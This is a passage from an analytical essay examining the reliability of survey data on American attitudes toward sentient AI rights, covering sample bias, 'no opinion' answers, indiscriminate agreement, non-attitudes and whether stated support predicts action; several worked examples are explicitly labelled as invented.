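The choice of sample matters most for claims about how many Americans hold a view. In 2021, 35% of Martínez and Winter's respondents thought that sentient AI should be able to sue. If a national sample were 0.14 standard deviations more supportive, as on the treatment index, the figure would be about 40%. If it were 0.45 more supportive, as on concern for kinds of AI, the figure would be about 53%, a majority. The smaller correction is more plausible, because Martínez and Winter told people to assume that the AI could feel. But nobody can know the right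 correction for a question that only Prolific users have answered, and the platform's users may have changed between 2021 and 2024.

Unusual samples are less of a problem for randomised experiments. In the Corion studies, the people who read about a sentient Corion and the people who read about one without feelings all came from Prolific, so the unusual sample cannot explain the difference between the two groups. It could still change the size of the effect, because telling people that an AI has feelings may matter more to a group that starts out convinced that no AI has any.

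Pauketat and colleagues give the example of an advocacy message that persuades people on Prolific but works less well on the general public, because Prolific has unusually many vegans, vegetarians and non-religious people. Diet is unlikely to matter much, because vegans and vegetarians made up 6% of the Prolific sample and 3% of the Ipsos sample, too few to move an average far. Religion could matter more. In the Prolific sample, 36% reported no religion, compared with 22% in the Ipsos sample, although the published Ipsos figure leaves out atheists because it omits any group of 5% or less.

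### People without an opinion

The AIMS agreement shares omit people who choose "no opinion", which amounts to assuming that they would divide in the same proportions as everyone else if they had to choose. The Sentience Institute's exact 2021 results can be used to test other assumptions. For legal rights, 14.49% had no opinion. For the ban, the best available figure is 14.94%, the average that Pauketat and colleagues give for the ban and two similar statements.

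| How to treat "no opinion" | Legal rights for sentient AI | Ban on developing sentient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out, as AIMS does | 37.2% | 57.7% |
| Keep it in the total, or assume that all of these people would disagree | 31.8% | 49.1% |
| Assume that all of these people would agree | 46.3% | 64.0% |

Supporters of legal rights would still be a minority even if everyone without an opinion came out in favour. A majority for the ban is less certain, because it requires about one in 16 of the undecided to support it, but it is still very likely.

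"No opinion" answers have much less influence on the averages that make up an index. The national sample averaged 3.81 out of 7 on protective policies in 2024. In 2021, about 18% of answers to these statements were "no opinion", which the team scores as 4. If the share was the same in 2024, the average without those answers would be 3.77.

### Agreeing with whatever the questionnaire says

The 2021 questionnaire has 21 statements about how to treat sentient AI and about policies and campaigns on it. Agreeing with any of them means supporting protection for AI or restrictions on its development. No statement in the questionnaire is paired with its exact opposite, so a person who tends to agree with statements regardless of their content will look like a strong supporter of both protection and restriction.

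A simple model gives an idea of how large the problem could be. Suppose that a share *a* of people agree with everything and the rest answer sincerely. Then

published share = a + (1 − a) × sincere share

and the sincere share is (published share − a) ÷ (1 − a). The model also sets a ceiling on *a*, because people who agree with everything also agree with the least popular statements. In the 2023 supplement only 26.8% supported legal rights for AIs in general. People who agree with everything therefore cannot be more than about 27% of those with an opinion, and the true share is probably much lower, since that would leave no sincere supporters at all.

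At 15%, they would reduce support for welfare standards from 57.5% to exactly 50%. Support for respect would still be a majority even at the ceiling, falling from 71.1% to about 60%.

The ceiling applies only to people who agree indiscriminately. Others may agree out of politeness when a statement sounds reasonable but disagree when it sounds extreme. This milder habit would inflate the figures for respect and research safeguards more than the figure for legal rights, and the model cannot put an upper bound on its effect.

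The 2024 samples give a hint of how common it is to agree with statements regardless of their content. Ipsos respondents scored higher than Prolific respondents on protecting AI, but also on banning it and on feeling threatened by it. If an extra tenth of the Ipsos sample had answered "agree" to everything, the gaps between the samples would be about 0.22 on treatment and 0.24 on protective policies, close to the actual 0.19 and 0.23. The gaps on bans and threat would be 0.15, well short of the actual 0.31 and 0.25, so indiscriminate agreement cannot be the whole explanation.

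However, when the questionnaire listed experiences with AI and asked people to tick all that applied, 32% of Prolific respondents and 15% of Ipsos respondents claimed to have read a book about AI ethics or the moral status of AI. Both figures are hard to believe. Overclaiming experiences is not the same as agreeing with opinions, but the higher Prolific figure is a reason not to assume that Prolific users are always the more careful respondents.

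To measure the habit properly, researchers could give half of a sample the statement that sentient AIs should have legal rights and the other half the statement that they should not. Without any bias, the shares agreeing with each statement would add up to 100%. If 38% agreed with the first and 72% with the second, the extra 10 points would come from people who agree either way. Sincere support for rights among the other 90% would then be (38 − 10) ÷ 90, or 31%.

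### Opinions formed on the spot

Some people who had no view before reading a survey question choose an answer anyway. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. They differ from a habit of agreeing, because someone without a view may agree or disagree.

The "no opinion" rates suggest that many people have not settled their views on sentient AI. In 2021 they averaged 17% on the treatment of sentient AI, compared with 11% on whether AI may be harmful, so people seem to find questions about harm from AI easier to answer than questions about their obligations to it.

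Many more people may lack a firm view without saying so. In the same survey, about 65% doubted or denied that AI could ever be sentient, but only 14.49% had no opinion on legal rights for sentient AI. So at least half of all respondents took a side on the rights of a being they doubted or denied could exist. Some of them were reasoning conditionally, as a person can have a view on how to treat visitors from another planet. Others had probably never considered the matter before the survey.

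Unlike a habit of agreeing, random answers pull every figure towards 50%, so unpopular statements look more popular and popular ones less so. The table applies both kinds of error to results from the main 2023 wave. The sizes of the errors are invented, and the figures for random answers assume that people without a view are equally likely to agree or disagree.

| Statement | Published | If 15% agree with everything | If 30% answer at random |
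|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 71.1% | 66.0% | 80.1% |
| Support for a ban on developing sentient AI | 61.5% | 54.7% | 66.4% |
| Support for welfare standards | 57.5% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Support for legal rights | 37.7% | 26.7% | 32.4% |

Under both assumptions, most people support treating sentient AI with respect but oppose giving it legal rights. Support for legal rights is below the published 37.7% in both cases, so that figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

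Interviewing the same people twice would show how many answers are random. If people without a view choose a side by chance each time, half of them will switch between interviews. A study in which 20% of people switched would imply that 40% had no real view, provided nobody had changed their mind for a good reason. AIMS cannot provide this evidence because each wave samples new people.

Mendelová (2023), in *Humans, artificial intelligence and sentience*, a master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, looked for structure in the 2021 AIMS answers. She used latent class analysis, a statistical technique that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and found three groups of comparable size:

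- The oldest group, and the one that had read and watched least about AI, contained both strong supporters and strong opponents of protecting it. Its members tended to see sentient AI as dangerous.
- The youngest group supported the welfare of AI but preferred passive support to taking part themselves.
- The group with the most experience of working with AI also supported its welfare, but was sometimes unsure whether particular harmful actions were wrong.

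Mendelová suggests that people may be reluctant to include sentient AI in the moral circle because they lack information or because other social issues matter more to them. The survey did not test either explanation. Her first group's answers fit the idea that people who know little about AI answer unpredictably, but they would look the same if these people had firm but differing views. Her third group counts against the idea that information would settle the matter, since the people most familiar with AI were still unsure.

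### What stated support predicts

Most people who support protections for sentient AI have never had to act on that support. The 2021 questionnaire does not mention the cost of any protection. For example, it includes the statement that governments and private corporations should fund research that protects sentient AIs, without mentioning taxes. In 2023, that statement drew much more agreement than a statement about joining a demonstration.

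Some studies have measured smaller commitments. In 2018, Spence and colleagues asked 167 students whether they would sign a petition on robot rights, and 46% were willing. Although signing takes only seconds, more than half were unwilling. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 7.6 points, but these were students, surveyed before most people had talked to a chatbot. The 46% is still higher than the share of the American public who supported legal rights for sentient AI in AIMS, perhaps because students are younger or because signing a petition is less of a commitment than changing the law. In the 2022 study of psychological predictors, giving part of a bonus to charity was only weakly linked to attitudes to AI.

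Animals provide a better-documented comparison. According to Mendelová, most AIMS respondents in 2021 wanted animals in the moral circle and ranked their welfare among the most important social issues in the world. In the 2024 national sample, 90% ate meat. If opinion on animals changed little between the waves, at least two in five Americans ranked animal welfare that highly and also ate meat. Many of them would see no contradiction, because they want farm animals to live well before slaughter. Their answers show that they care about animals in some way, but not what they would give up for them.

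Pauketat and colleagues have drawn the same comparison with farmed animals. Unlike with meat, though, nobody has yet had to give up a sentient AI, so people have no habit to defend. If companies and households came to depend on such systems, opinion might shift to fit what they were already doing.

Responses to the AIMS statement on a labour ban and the experiment by Lima and colleagues both suggest that support falls when protecting AI would require people to give something up. A survey could measure this effect by randomly varying the price of protection. In an invented example, one group would say whether it supports welfare standards for sentient AI, with no price mentioned. Other groups would first read that the standards would add $5 or $20 a month to the price of AI services. If support fell from 57% to 50% at $5, most supporters would be willing to pay something. If it fell to 25%,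 more than half of the original support would have depended on protection being free. Dana, the invented veterinary nurse, might accept the $5 and refuse the $20, as she does with the more expensive eggs.

A common weakness of survey answers about prices is that respondents don't have to pay. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving people real money and letting them donate some of it to an organisation that works on AI welfare. Donations would still measure support for the organisation, and someone could refuse to give because they distrusted it.

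### Does opinion matter without action?

The usual defence of these surveys is that public opinion can shape policy even if people do little to act on it. The essay *AI rights will divide us* argues that the views of the public and key decision-makers on AI matter most in the end. It points out that people may not listen to philosophers and experts, and could disagree with them. For example, most lay people might feel sure that an AI is sentient while experts believe that it only imitates human features.

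Stated support for AI welfare is easiest to defend as sincere when it is for rules that bind everybody. A person may not pay extra for a chatbot from a company with high welfare standards, since one customer makes little difference and competitors would undercut the company, but can still sincerely vote for a law that holds every company to the same standards. Similarly, the UK recognised animals as sentient in law in 2022, although most people there eat them.

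Politicians also need to know how much voters care. Someone who "somewhat agrees" with legal rights for AI may not notice how their representative votes on it, while a company facing a ban on AI labour will. Mendelová reports that all three of her groups rejected the claim that AI welfare is among the most important social issues today. When the Noble poll of June 2026 made people choose between giving AI rights or personhood and treating it as a tool, only 11% chose rights or personhood.

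Pauketat and colleagues suggested after the 2021 wave that advocates might achieve more in the near term by seeking a ban on developing sentient AI than by seeking better labour standards for it, because the ban had more support. They inferred the ban's political chances from the number of supporters, without accounting for how hard opponents would fight. The whole AI industry could oppose a law against sentient AI if nobody can say which systems would break it. Research safeguards look like the better prospect on the same data, since about two-thirds of people with an opinion supported them in 2023 and scientists would bear most of the burden.
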